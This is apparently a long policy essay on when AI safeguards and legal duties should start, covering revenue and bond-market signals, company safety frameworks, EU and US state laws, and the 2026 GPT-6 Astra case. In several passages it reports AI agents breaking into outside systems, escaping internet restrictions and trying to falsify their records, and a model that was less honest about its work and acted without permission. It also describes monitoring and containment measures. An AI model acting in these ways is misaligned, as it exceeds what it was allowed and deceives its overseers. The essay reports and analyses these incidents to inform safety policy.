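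Revenue is still a rough guide to danger. An unreleased model earns nothing from customers, and the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face never had any customers. A price war can cut revenue while models improve. Customers also pay for work such as programming and bookkeeping, so a company's accounts wouldn't show that its newest model had become good at designing pathogens.

Revenue can also help test whether growth comes first. Suppose someone who expects a sudden takeoff thinks yearly revenue from general-purpose AI could level off beforehand anywhere between $10 million and $10 trillion, with each of the six factors of ten in that range equally likely. Once revenue passes $100 billion, only a third of that range remains. Someone who expected revenue to keep rising through every level would have been certain it would pass $100 billion, so the odds in favour of the gradual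 view triple.

People who expect a sudden takeoff can object that they never made this prediction. They could easily have expected large sales of weak AI systems before a sudden change, because translation alone is reportedly a $60 billion industry and free software was doing some of that work, badly, in the 1990s. Revenue in the trillions would be harder to explain this way.

Rising revenue can therefore be worrying, because it suggests that capabilities are advancing, but also reassuring, because it supports the view that economic growth will provide warning of danger.

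### What economic forecasts are for

Adoption is the right stage for forecasting income tax receipts, unemployment benefits, retraining and most private investment, because these change when employers change what they pay and whom they hire. A finance ministry estimating its 2029 income tax receipts gains little from knowing when an AI model could first do an accountant's job.

Suppose AI can do 30% of the work in an occupation with a million workers, but firms employing only a tenth of them adopt it in the first year. AI would then take over work equal to about 30,000 full-time jobs. A government that planned only around what AI can do would prepare for 300,000. Layoffs could number fewer than 30,000, because firms may use the saved time to do more work.

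Productivity may even appear to fall at first. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes the "productivity J-curve" of the economists Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson. A firm that adopts a general-purpose technology has to invest in new routines and skills, but statisticians mostly don't count this as investment. If a firm moves 5 of its 100 workers from making products to redesigning how the firm works, its measured output per worker falls by about 5%, even though those 5 are building something valuable. The gains show up later. An economist who didn't allow for this might conclude that the technology had failed.

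Forecasts for the period after AGI depend heavily on their assumptions. Korinek and Suh (2024) describe scenarios in which wages rise, stagnate or collapse. A budget office can't use benchmarks alone to choose between these scenarios, because wages also depend on which tasks people still do and how quickly firms automate the rest.

### Why economic forecasters also need the capability date

Economic forecasters have to consider capability, because adoption affects when the next capability arrives. Davidson estimates the "effective compute" of the largest training run by multiplying the quality of AI software, the computing power each dollar buys and the amount spent. Customers supply some of that money, and investors supply some because they expect more customers.

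Davidson's best guess is that AI able to do all mental work needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of it. In a simple version of his model, which leaves out the effects of using AI, effective compute grows about 3.2-fold a year and closes this gap in eight years. If extra revenue let a developer add one more doubling of its spending each year, effective compute would grow about 6.3-fold a year and close the gap in five years.

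His fuller model shows the same feedback. Closing the gap takes about twelve years when only human investment drives progress, but about five when AI also speeds up research and economic growth. Higher spending explains only part of that difference. Still, a forecast of rapid adoption implies an earlier date for the next dangerous capability, and a collapse in AI investment would probably delay it.

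A catastrophe would also make an economic forecast wrong, and most growth forecasts assume that none will happen. That assumption hardly matters when forecasting next quarter's inflation, but it matters more when deciding whether to build a power station that takes decades to pay for itself.

The chance of catastrophe over a given period depends heavily on when the risk begins. Suppose that once a capability exists, it brings a 1% chance of catastrophe each year. If it arrives now, the chance of a catastrophe within ten years is about 10%. If the risk began only when AI adoption had visibly changed the economy, say in the eighth year, the chance would be about 3%. A forecaster who used that later date for disasters as well as jobs would miss more than two thirds of the risk.

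Some economists include the danger in their models. According to *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Jones (2024) weighs faster growth against existential risk, while Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) find that a society may do best to adopt a powerful technology gradually when its harms are uncertain. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) concludes that society invests far too little in AI safety, but its results are extremely sensitive to how much people dislike risk. Such models can show which assumptions favour caution, but not how likely disaster is.

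### What interest rates can reveal

Financial markets might supply that probability, or at least a limit on it. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that long-term interest rates should rise if investors expect transformative AI, whether they think it will make people rich or kill them. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer or to die before they can spend the money, so borrowers would have to offer higher rates to attract lenders.

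In an earlier post, Chow and colleagues use a standard formula:

Real interest rate = discount rate + (preference for smooth consumption × expected growth)

The discount rate includes the chance of death, so a 1% yearly chance of human extinction adds about one percentage point to the interest rate. With a discount rate of 1% and a smoothing preference of 1, growth of 2% implies a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% implies 31%.

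No such rates existed at the end of 2022, when the 30-year real rate in the United States was 1.6%. Chow and colleagues put Cotra's probabilities for transformative AI into a version of the formula that allows for uncertainty. They assumed that such AI would have a 15% chance of causing extinction and would otherwise raise growth to 30% a year.

| Investors' belief at the end of 2022 | Predicted rise in the 30-year real rate |
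|---|---|
| 10% chance of transformative AI by 2043 | 0.5 percentage points |
| 20% chance by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% chance by 2043 (Cotra's probabilities) | About 3 points |
| 50% chance by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% chance by 2027 | 13 points |

Chow and colleagues conclude that markets decisively rejected timelines of less than ten years. They argue that either investors were right or anyone who expected AI sooner could make a lot of money by betting on higher interest rates.

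The figures are much stronger evidence against confident short timelines than against a substantial risk. Even with no chance of transformative AI, the model predicts a real rate of 2.8%, which is 1.2 percentage points above the actual rate. That error is larger than the effect of a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043. Real rates also rose by about two points during 2022, probably because of inflation, the war in Ukraine and central-bank policy. Investors could therefore have believed in a 20% chance without any detectable effect on these rates.

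*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) nevertheless uses interest rates and other asset prices as evidence for its forecast. On Chow and colleagues' figures, a 10% chance would raise interest rates by only half a percentage point compared with no chance, so low rates give little support to an estimate below 1%.

A forecaster also can't tell from interest rates whether investors expect growth or disaster. When Chow and colleagues vary the chance that transformative AI causes extinction from 0% to 100%, the predicted rate rises only from 5.8% to 6.3%. But people may save more to prepare for a catastrophe that would leave survivors, and that saving pushes rates down.

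Other economists doubt that faster growth has to raise interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". For example, people who expect AI to make software almost free, but not housing, may still want to save for a house. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model by Caleb Maresca in which people differ and do not all share equally in growth. In his main calculations, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the risk-free interest rate falls to near zero.

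Chow and colleagues had considered inequality, but argued that wealthy investors have the most influence on rates and that growth of 30% a year would necessarily benefit almost everyone. Maresca's result suggests that the prediction still fails despite these arguments, at least for growth of 11%.

Evidence from model releases also complicates the argument. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines US government bonds around 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell instead of rising, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

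In the standard model, this would mean that the average release lowered investors' forecast of yearly consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. Thirty such cuts to the growth forecast would total about 1.5 points, which is hard to believe. Andrews and Farboodi mention other explanations. AI gains may go to wealthy people who save much of their income, or make US government debt look safer by improving the government's finances. Their data can't show which explanation is right. But the falls in yields suggest that investors do take AI seriously, so low yields don't prove that they have dismissed it.

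Even a perfectly efficient bond market would be a poor guide to most of the dangers that come with capability arrival. Its prices would reflect how much investors expect to consume over the next thirty years and whether they expect to be alive. The theft of a model, or an attack that shut down a group of hospitals, would barely change those expectations.

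## When a company's safeguards must be ready

AI developers test a new model's abilities to decide when to protect it. They can't use growth figures or bond prices for this, because neither would necessarily change if a thief copied the model or its agents broke into outside systems. Most of the developers' safety policies follow a rule that the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) sets out: if a model has a certain capability, certain safeguards must be in place, and the developer will delay development or release if they aren't. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to make sure that customers had no easy way to get that help.

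People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can still agree on such a rule, because it takes effect only once a model has the capability. The company must still decide whether the safeguards must be ready before training, internal use or release.

### What the companies' policies require

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* distinguishes two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model with High capability needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and one with Critical capability also needs them during development. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a group of internal safety leaders reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership makes the final decision.

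The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, from the same month, welcomes the framework's attention to misaligned models during internal use. But it objects that the framework isn't much of a commitment, because OpenAI doesn't state how sure it must be that a safeguard works. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, applies to released models, and to internal models only when they might get around human oversight.

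Since the summer, OpenAI has changed its practice more than its published framework. In August it announced a revision of the Preparedness Framework, but it doesn't appear to have published one by the start of December. It described its new procedures in a November post, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). OpenAI now divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. During research it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it can't yet be confident of the model's alignment.

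Anthropic rewrote its equivalent, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026. The company now publishes a roadmap of dated safety goals and regular risk reports. Nathan Calvin, whose complaints Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, objects that the new policy abandons Anthropic's earlier commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it can't give enough assurance of safety. Calvin also criticises a separate "frontier compliance framework" for having no binding rules on internal use.

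Anthropic reviews models before deploying them internally, as its *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes. The report argues that known kinds of misalignment are less likely to cause catastrophic harm through customers' use of the models than through the company's own use. If that is right, a review just before public release would come after the more dangerous stage, internal use, had begun.

Anthropic has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, and another for novel ones, CB-2. In June, it judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2. By August, it had revised its thresholds for novel weapons and automated AI research. A revision can make a threshold clearer, but it can also delay when a rule applies, particularly if the company revises the threshold as its models approach it.

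Google DeepMind had also published a relatively detailed if-then framework by 2024. It tests its Gemini models with automated assessments and teams of specialists, and Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* notes that the company reports on advanced capabilities separately from content safety. The separation is useful because a model that refuses all harmful requests in a test may still be able to fulfil them.

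### GPT-6 Astra reaches the Critical level

OpenAI first had to apply its rule for Critical models in August 2026. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

The next table lists OpenAI's decisions about Astra and its other advanced models over the following weeks.

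| Date in 2026 | Decision | Stage affected |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI can't rule out that Astra is Critical, and pauses Astra work that falls short of new security rules | Training and internal use |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it paused some training for two weeks, and that its largest planned run remains on hold | Training |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts the large run | Training |
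| 1 September | OpenAI declares Astra Critical | Training, internal use and release |
| 3 September | OpenAI begins a restricted rollout of Astra | Release |
| After 20 September | OpenAI stops training and testing its most capable models for 11 days | Training |
| Late September | OpenAI cancels the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Release |

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its conclusion the night before, based on tests from the past few days. Establishing that Astra was Critical took another 25 days. By then Astra had scored perfectly on a test of writing attacks for known flaws. Astra might have seen the answers in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent flaws. While attempting it, Astra used two previously unknown flaws. Experts also watched Astra turn flaws in a hardened browser into a working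 attack on the computer running it.

OpenAI was right to act on 7 August. If it had waited for this evidence, staff and automated systems would have kept using a Critical model under weaker controls for more than three weeks. But Astra already had most of these capabilities when the tests revealed them, and many of the safeguards for the development stage weren't ready. The August announcement lists isolated test environments, tighter network access and stronger encryption of the model's parameters as measures that OpenAI was still introducing.

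Eleven days later, a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold because engineers hadn't moved them to secure systems, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, as saying that however long the upgrade takes, "that's how long people are unable to proceed with their workloads".

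The safeguards for customers were further along because OpenAI had been improving them since it released its first High model in February. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempted cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% would have had to get past other layers, such as classifiers. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work.

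OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also reports a test based on the Hugging Face attack. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of trials, and Astra never did. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI designed and ran the test itself, and such progress can reverse, as it soon did with Astra's successor.

### Training pauses and a cancelled release

The two-week pause in the summer followed the attack on Hugging Face. It affected reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks, on models that OpenAI intended to release. The September halt began after a model in training got through a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions. OpenAI has since built a system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a command.

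In a separate case, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz, quoting the Wall Street Journal, reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and that it more often went ahead without permission or tried to use outside tools that might be unsafe. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the cancellation part of the normal course of business, because users wouldn't have liked the model. A company gives up less by cancelling a product that customers would dislike, so this decision doesn't show what OpenAI would do with a model that was both dangerous and very popular.

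Cancelling the release also couldn't protect OpenAI from anything the model did during training and testing. OpenAI hopes to use the same underlying model for further training, so it still needs the safeguards at those stages.

By the end of November, Anthropic had also postponed the full internal deployment of one model, paused general releases of new frontier models and delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. The company will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future ones, although Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days. Two weeks gives staff time to test a model for problems, but probably not to build a safeguard they find is missing.

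### Safety cases before further training

In aviation and nuclear power, companies often have to make a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines a safety case as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that the risks of deploying a system in a particular way are low enough. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, also define it in terms of deployment.

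OpenAI proposed an earlier requirement in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September). Developers would have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that standard an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody can fully predict.

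A safety case for training can't rely on tests of the finished model, because there isn't one yet. The developer has to show instead that it could contain the model and notice if something went wrong. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes some of the proposed measures:

- Staff and AI agents check training tasks, so that the model doesn't earn rewards for cheating.
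- Automated graders can't see the model's chain of thought, so training doesn't teach it to hide its reasoning.
- Versions of the model from partway through training try to break out of the test environment, and engineers close the gaps they find.
- The company stores records of agents' work in a form that nobody can alter.
- A monitoring system alerts a member of staff and automatically pauses a run before it causes harm.

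Several of these measures would probably have helped OpenAI prevent or investigate the attack on Hugging Face. But the proposal covers only reinforcement learning, so OpenAI also needs the reviews it described in November for internal use and release.

OpenAI also still decides for itself whether its safety case is good enough. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that four outside organisations will now examine its work. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo Research will study models, including some not yet released. If these organisations can publish unfavourable findings during a run, OpenAI will find it harder to continue based on a weak safety case.

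### Which stage each safeguard must precede

No single stage suits every safeguard, because the people or systems that might cause harm get access at different times.

| Safeguard | Must be ready before | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Security for stored parameters | Training produces a dangerous model | Thieves copy the model |
| Isolation and monitoring of agents | Training or testing with tools | Agents break into other systems |
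| Limits on what staff can do with the model | Internal use | Employees misuse it |
| Refusals, classifiers and checks on customers | Limited or public release | Outsiders misuse it |

Companies may have more time for the measures in the last row. Anthropic released its Mythos-class models to the public 105 days after it began using them internally, so its engineers had that much longer to prepare safeguards for public users than for staff. The extra time doesn't help with theft or with agents that act without permission.

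### Working back from an early estimate

A safeguard that takes a year to build has to be under way a year before the company needs it. Nobody knows exactly when that will be, so the company has to choose a date from a range of forecasts. The rule is:

Latest start = early estimate of the capability's arrival − time needed to build the safeguard

In this invented example, forecasters give a dangerous capability a 10% chance of arriving within 12 months, 25% within 18 months, 40% within two years, 50% within 30 months and 60% within three years. A safeguard against it takes a year to build. The table shows the chance that the capability arrives before the safeguard is ready, and how that chance changes if the work overruns by six months.

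| Work starts | Safeguard ready on schedule | Chance of being late | Chance if work overruns by 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | Month 12 | 10% | 25% |
| Month 6 | Month 18 | 25% | 40% |
| Month 18 | Month 30 | 50% | 60% |

The last row shows a company that plans around the median forecast. Even if its engineers finish exactly on schedule, there is a 50% chance that its safeguards will be late.

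How early the company should aim to finish depends on the cost of being early or late. Let E be the cost of having a safeguard ready one month too soon, L the cost of having it one month too late, and p the chance of being late. Finishing a month sooner saves L if the safeguard would have been late, and wastes E if it wouldn't. The company should therefore keep bringing the date forward as long as p × L is greater than (1 − p) × E. The two are equal when:

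p = E ÷ (E + L)

If being a month late is nine times as bad as being a month early, the company should accept only a 10% chance of being late. Planning around the median makes sense only if the two are equally bad.

A company that reliably stops work when its safeguards aren't ready can limit L, the loss from being late, to roughly the loss from a pause. One that continues risks severe harm, so L is much larger and it has to start work on safeguards sooner. If Calvin is right that Anthropic no longer promises to stop on its own, Anthropic has more reason to finish its safeguards early.

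Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives an example of how long such work takes. On 19 February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal system that could find ways around its chemical and biological safeguards at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. It aimed to finish by 1 January 2027 but warned that research progress was hard to predict. It finished on 6 October 2026, after about seven and a half months.

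OpenAI released its first High model in February and found about six months later that it couldn't rule out Critical for Astra. If it had started a project as long as Anthropic's only at that release, it would have finished at least a month late. A year-long project would have finished about six months late.

### Growth between tests

A company also has to allow for progress between tests. If the time horizon of its models doubles every four months, then over three months it grows by a factor of:

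2^(3/4) ≈ 1.7

If a company's model can do 10-hour tasks at one test, its successor might therefore be able to do 17-hour tasks by the next. If the company believes that danger begins at 16 hours, it should get its safeguards ready in response to the 10-hour result.

The margin has to be much larger if the company starts building safeguards only after a test result. The table adds the building time to the three months between tests and shows how much the time horizon would grow over the whole period. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, gives doubling times of five and seven months for AI capabilities in cybersecurity and software development, and the table includes both.

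| Time needed to build the safeguard | Doubling every 4 months | Every 5 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, already built | 1.7 times | 1.5 times | 1.3 times |
| 7.5 months | 6.2 times | 4.3 times | 2.8 times |
| 12 months | 13.5 times | 8 times | 4.4 times |

If the time horizon of a company's models doubles every four months, and the company needs a year to build a safeguard, it should start when the horizon is less than a thirteenth of the dangerous level. The models may look harmless then, and managers may find it hard to justify the expense.

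These calculations assume steady growth, but companies often make progress in jumps. Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance in hacking, so a margin based on the average trend might have been too small. A time horizon also doesn't measure danger directly. Testing more often shortens the interval between results but not the time needed to build safeguards.

### When a threshold has no clear date

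Critics can object that this planning rule needs an arrival date and thresholds are too vague to provide one. In *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that companies haven't rigorously justified their numerical thresholds and that attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour can fail to reveal it. She wants companies to be held accountable when they wrongly classify a dangerous model as safe.

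OpenAI's definition of Critical is open to interpretation, so two experts could agree on everything Astra did and still disagree about whether the systems it broke into were "many" or "hardened". The arrival of automated AI research may be even harder to date. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic warned, in a filing for its stock market listing, that it might soon reach its threshold for sharply accelerated progress. The company hadn't found that any current model exceeded the threshold, but it admitted that it hadn't always noticed past accelerations immediately and might not notice future ones immediately either.

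In *People must remain in control of the future*, from 30 November, OpenAI proposed basing shared thresholds largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other tests. Perplexity gives an exact number, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that it is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much better at hacking without crossing a perplexity threshold.

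Uncertainty about when a capability will arrive is a good reason to start work on safeguards earlier. If reasonable experts would place its arrival anywhere between March and September, a cautious company should be ready by March. OpenAI did something similar in August, when it tightened its controls as soon as it couldn't rule out the Critical level. Companies could make this a general rule by deciding in advance which test results would lead them to start work on a safeguard and which would lead them to stop training.

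A vague threshold does more damage when the company that interprets it would also lose money from a pause, because the company can then choose the latest plausible date. Outside assessors can make this harder, but only if they see the results before the company decides.

### The cost of being early

Safeguards also slow down useful work. OpenAI warns that Astra's extra checks may interrupt legitimate tasks, including defensive cybersecurity and work that seems unrelated to hacking. Monitoring the agents inside the company adds about 20% to the computing power their work needs. With a fixed number of computers, work that used to take a team 10 weeks would take 12.

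That is a substantial loss, but a two-week pause loses just as much. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI's summer pause didn't stop all its research, and earlier monitoring might not have prevented the pause. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI monitored its most advanced training runs and internal deployments, but not every run or test in which a model used tools.

A company can also disrupt customers less by building a safeguard early and switching it on later. Engineers could have a strict classifier ready a year ahead but start blocking requests only when tests showed that a model was close to the threshold. This wouldn't work for protection against theft, which has to be on from the start.

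Fist and colleagues recommend measures that cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the risks from automated AI research turn out to be small. Repairing a company's own systems is a good example, because it protects the company from ordinary hackers however AI develops. Amodei says that delaying the next model helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security issues, though he doesn't say how many were serious.

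A cautious company may still fall behind one that takes fewer precautions. OpenAI says its September pause hurt it competitively, and that it had to decide without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards. It wants all developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before they pass each new capability threshold, but hasn't said who would enforce this.

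## When legal duties should begin

A law can bind every developer at once, so a cautious company needn't lose ground to rivals that take fewer precautions. But legislators have to specify when each duty starts, usually long before anyone knows which model it will first apply to.

A duty can start on a calendar date, with an event such as a sale or the first internal use, or when a model reaches a measured capability.

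| Trigger | Who can tell that it has happened | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar date | Anyone | AI improves faster than legislators expected |
| Sale or public release | Anyone | Thieves or escaped agents do harm earlier |
| Internal use | The developer | The developer decides when testing becomes use |
| Measured capability | Whoever runs the tests | The tests come late or miss the ability |

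The triggers that most closely match the level of danger are also the hardest for outsiders to check, so most laws combine different triggers. California's law, for example, applies from a set date, but some of its duties begin only when a developer releases a model or uses it extensively.

### The cost of a later date

The EU's AI Act sets different start dates for different duties. Its rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, took effect on 2 August 2025. Its duties for "high-risk" uses such as hiring were due to start a year later. But an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force six days before that deadline (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). It postponed some of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and others to 2 August 2028.

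If the time horizon of the best models doubles every four months, it grows 16-fold in 16 months. If the best models could do 10-hour tasks at the original deadline, the best models at the new deadline could do 160-hour tasks, or about a month of full-time work. The next table gives the growth between the signing of three state laws and the start of the duties they impose, for doubling times of four and seven months.

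| Delay | Months | Growth if doubling takes 4 months | Growth if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, signing to start | 3 | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| New York's RAISE Act, signing to start | About 12 | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| EU high-risk duties, postponement | 16 | 16 times | 4.9 times |
| Illinois's SB 315, signing to first audits | At least 17 | 19 times | 5.4 times |

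For the EU's duties, this calculation overstates the harm of postponing them. Software that screens job applicants affects more people as more employers buy it, connect it to their records and train staff to use it. It doesn't become 16 times as unfair because the best models can do tasks 16 times as long. If, to use invented numbers, the share of employers using such software rose from 10% to 15% during the postponement, 50% more employers would be using it without the new duties. That would harm the applicants it wrongly rejects, but the increase in harm would be far less than sixteenfold.

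A start date based on how widely AI is used may suit rules about hiring, and it gives employers time to prepare. It would be a poor choice for a duty to protect a model's parameters from thieves, because a single theft from one developer is enough to cause the harm.

### Whether the EU Act covers unreleased models

Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release. Andrš (2026) starts from this fact in the Lawfare article *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, and argues that companies can't assume what they keep in-house falls outside the EU AI Act.

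The dispute depends on the difference between a model and a system, which is a tool or product built around a model. A company can bring a *system* under the Act by "putting it into service", which Article 3(11) defines to include supply "for own use". But for general-purpose *models*, Article 2(1)(a) mentions only "placing on the market". A developer could argue that it hasn't placed a model on any market if nobody outside the company can use it.

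Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, think most models in internal use are covered anyway. They rely on Recital 97, part of the Act's preamble, which treats a model as if it were on the market when its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Staff can rarely do much with a bare model, so a developer normally has to connect it to tools and company data, which makes it part of a system.

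This reading is reasonable, but recitals only guide how courts interpret EU law and don't create duties by themselves. The reading concerns internal use within the EU, so a company that confined a model to American staff and computers could also argue that it doesn't apply.

The Act also exempts research and testing done before a company puts a system into service or on the market (Article 2(8)), and systems built and used only for scientific research (Article 2(6)). Kwon and Casper argue that a company can't use these exemptions for a model that speeds up its commercial development. The exemptions may not cover a model that engineers use every day, but OpenAI could more plausibly claim them for agents in a hacking test. In January 2026, Kwon and Casper described the key boundaries as untested.

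Even a covered model may stay largely hidden from regulators. Under the Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show how they comply, signatories assess serious risks throughout a model's life and report serious incidents even if they never release the model. But they must give regulators a detailed report only when they place the model on the market. Kwon and Casper write that before then, regulators mainly see a high-level description of the company's safety processes. This is in tension with their reading of Recital 97, because a model that counts as being on the market should need the detailed report too.

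### What the state laws require for internal use

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws define "deploy" as making a model available to someone outside the company, so the public report on a new model is due only at release. But large developers also have several duties that apply to internal use:

- They must publish a framework that describes how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.
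- They must review their safeguards when deciding to release a model or "use it extensively internally".
- They must send the state confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.
- When they report a critical safety incident, they must state whether it involved internal use.

Kwon and Casper describe the two laws as nearly identical on internal use, but they differ in how officials find out about problems.

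| Provision | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury may be imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Developers must register with the state | No | Yes, every two years |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes, for staff who handle such risks | No |

A third law, Illinois's SB 315, passed in 2026. According to Transformer, it also addresses internal use, and from January 2028 it will require outside auditors to check whether companies follow their own safety plans, though the auditors won't judge the quality of those plans.

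All three laws share a weakness. Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, told Transformer that they don't require companies' safety practices to meet "any minimum bar for quality". In California, a single science adviser reviews the confidential summaries. An earlier version of the bill would have made the summaries public, but legislators dropped that requirement after companies opposed it. New York's financial regulator will be able to issue more detailed rules, so the state's law could become stricter without another vote.

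Neither California nor New York defines "extensively". The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack had only a few human users, but hundreds of agents ran on it at once. A company that counted employees might not consider this use extensive, while a regulator that counted agents or computing power would probably disagree. Legislators could remove the doubt by requiring the review before any internal use outside safety testing.

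After the attack, Mackenzie Arnold, a specialist in AI law, wrote that it seemingly wouldn't have been a reportable incident under any of the three laws. SB 53, for example, counts loss of control of a model as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and reveals a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Some of the agents tried to falsify their records, so a lawyer could argue that this part applied. But METR saw no sign that they were trying to deceive people, so Arnold was probably right.

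A simpler rule would require developers to report whenever their agents enter another organisation's systems without permission. With a 72-hour deadline, the US government would have heard about the probing of its Medicare website within three days of OpenAI discovering it, not 12 weeks after the event.

### When regulators can't see the trigger

Unclear scope is one of three gaps that Kwon and Casper find in the laws. The other two remain even if everyone agrees that a law applies.

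Companies can change an internal model constantly, but the laws are mostly written for finished products. Suppose a company assesses a model in January, then spends February training it on the company's own code and connecting it to other AI systems. By March the model may be able to do much more. But if the company judged each change too small to matter, it might not have to tell anyone until the next quarterly summary. The EU's Code requires a new assessment when capabilities change materially, but the developer decides what counts as material.

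Regulators may also not know which models exist. When a company releases a model, customers, researchers and rivals soon reveal what it can do. A model used only inside the company produces no such evidence. A proposed federal law from 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials demand a developer's code, training data and model parameters, but they would first have to know that the developer had a model worth examining. The bill's ban on deploying a model without complying wouldn't cover internal use, because the bill defines "deploy" as giving access outside the developer's custody.

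Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where US inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data as it arrives. New York's register is a small step in that direction. Officials will learn from it which companies to watch, but not what models those companies have.

### The export-control order of June 2026

Three days after Fable 5's public release, the US government issued an export-control order that made Anthropic suspend the model. This was the government's most forceful action against a model, and it shows that officials can use existing powers within days if a new model alarms them. But by then Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos-class models for 108 days, so the order would have come too late to prevent a theft or an escape during testing.

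Export controls are also poorly suited to these dangers. They restrict who may have a technology, and this order applied even within Anthropic because it covered the company's foreign employees. But they don't require a developer to isolate its agents or check a model before using it to build the next one, which are the measures needed against loss of control.

Much of the harm fell on customers, some of whom had already started work with Fable 5 when they lost access. With a rule already in place, Anthropic could have known before launch what evidence the government wanted, which would have been fairer to the company and its customers.

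### Amodei's proposals for earlier duties

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published three essays in 2026 on how governments should respond to AI. The June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted mandatory tests for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research.

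In September, Amodei argued for slowing AI development. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wrote that "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time well. He wanted outside evaluators inside every leading company, common standards among companies in democratic countries, and talks with authoritarian governments. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) adds that companies would need an exemption from US antitrust law to agree on limits. Amodei also suggested an international speed limit on AI that improves itself, which he compared to the SALT treaties that capped nuclear missiles.

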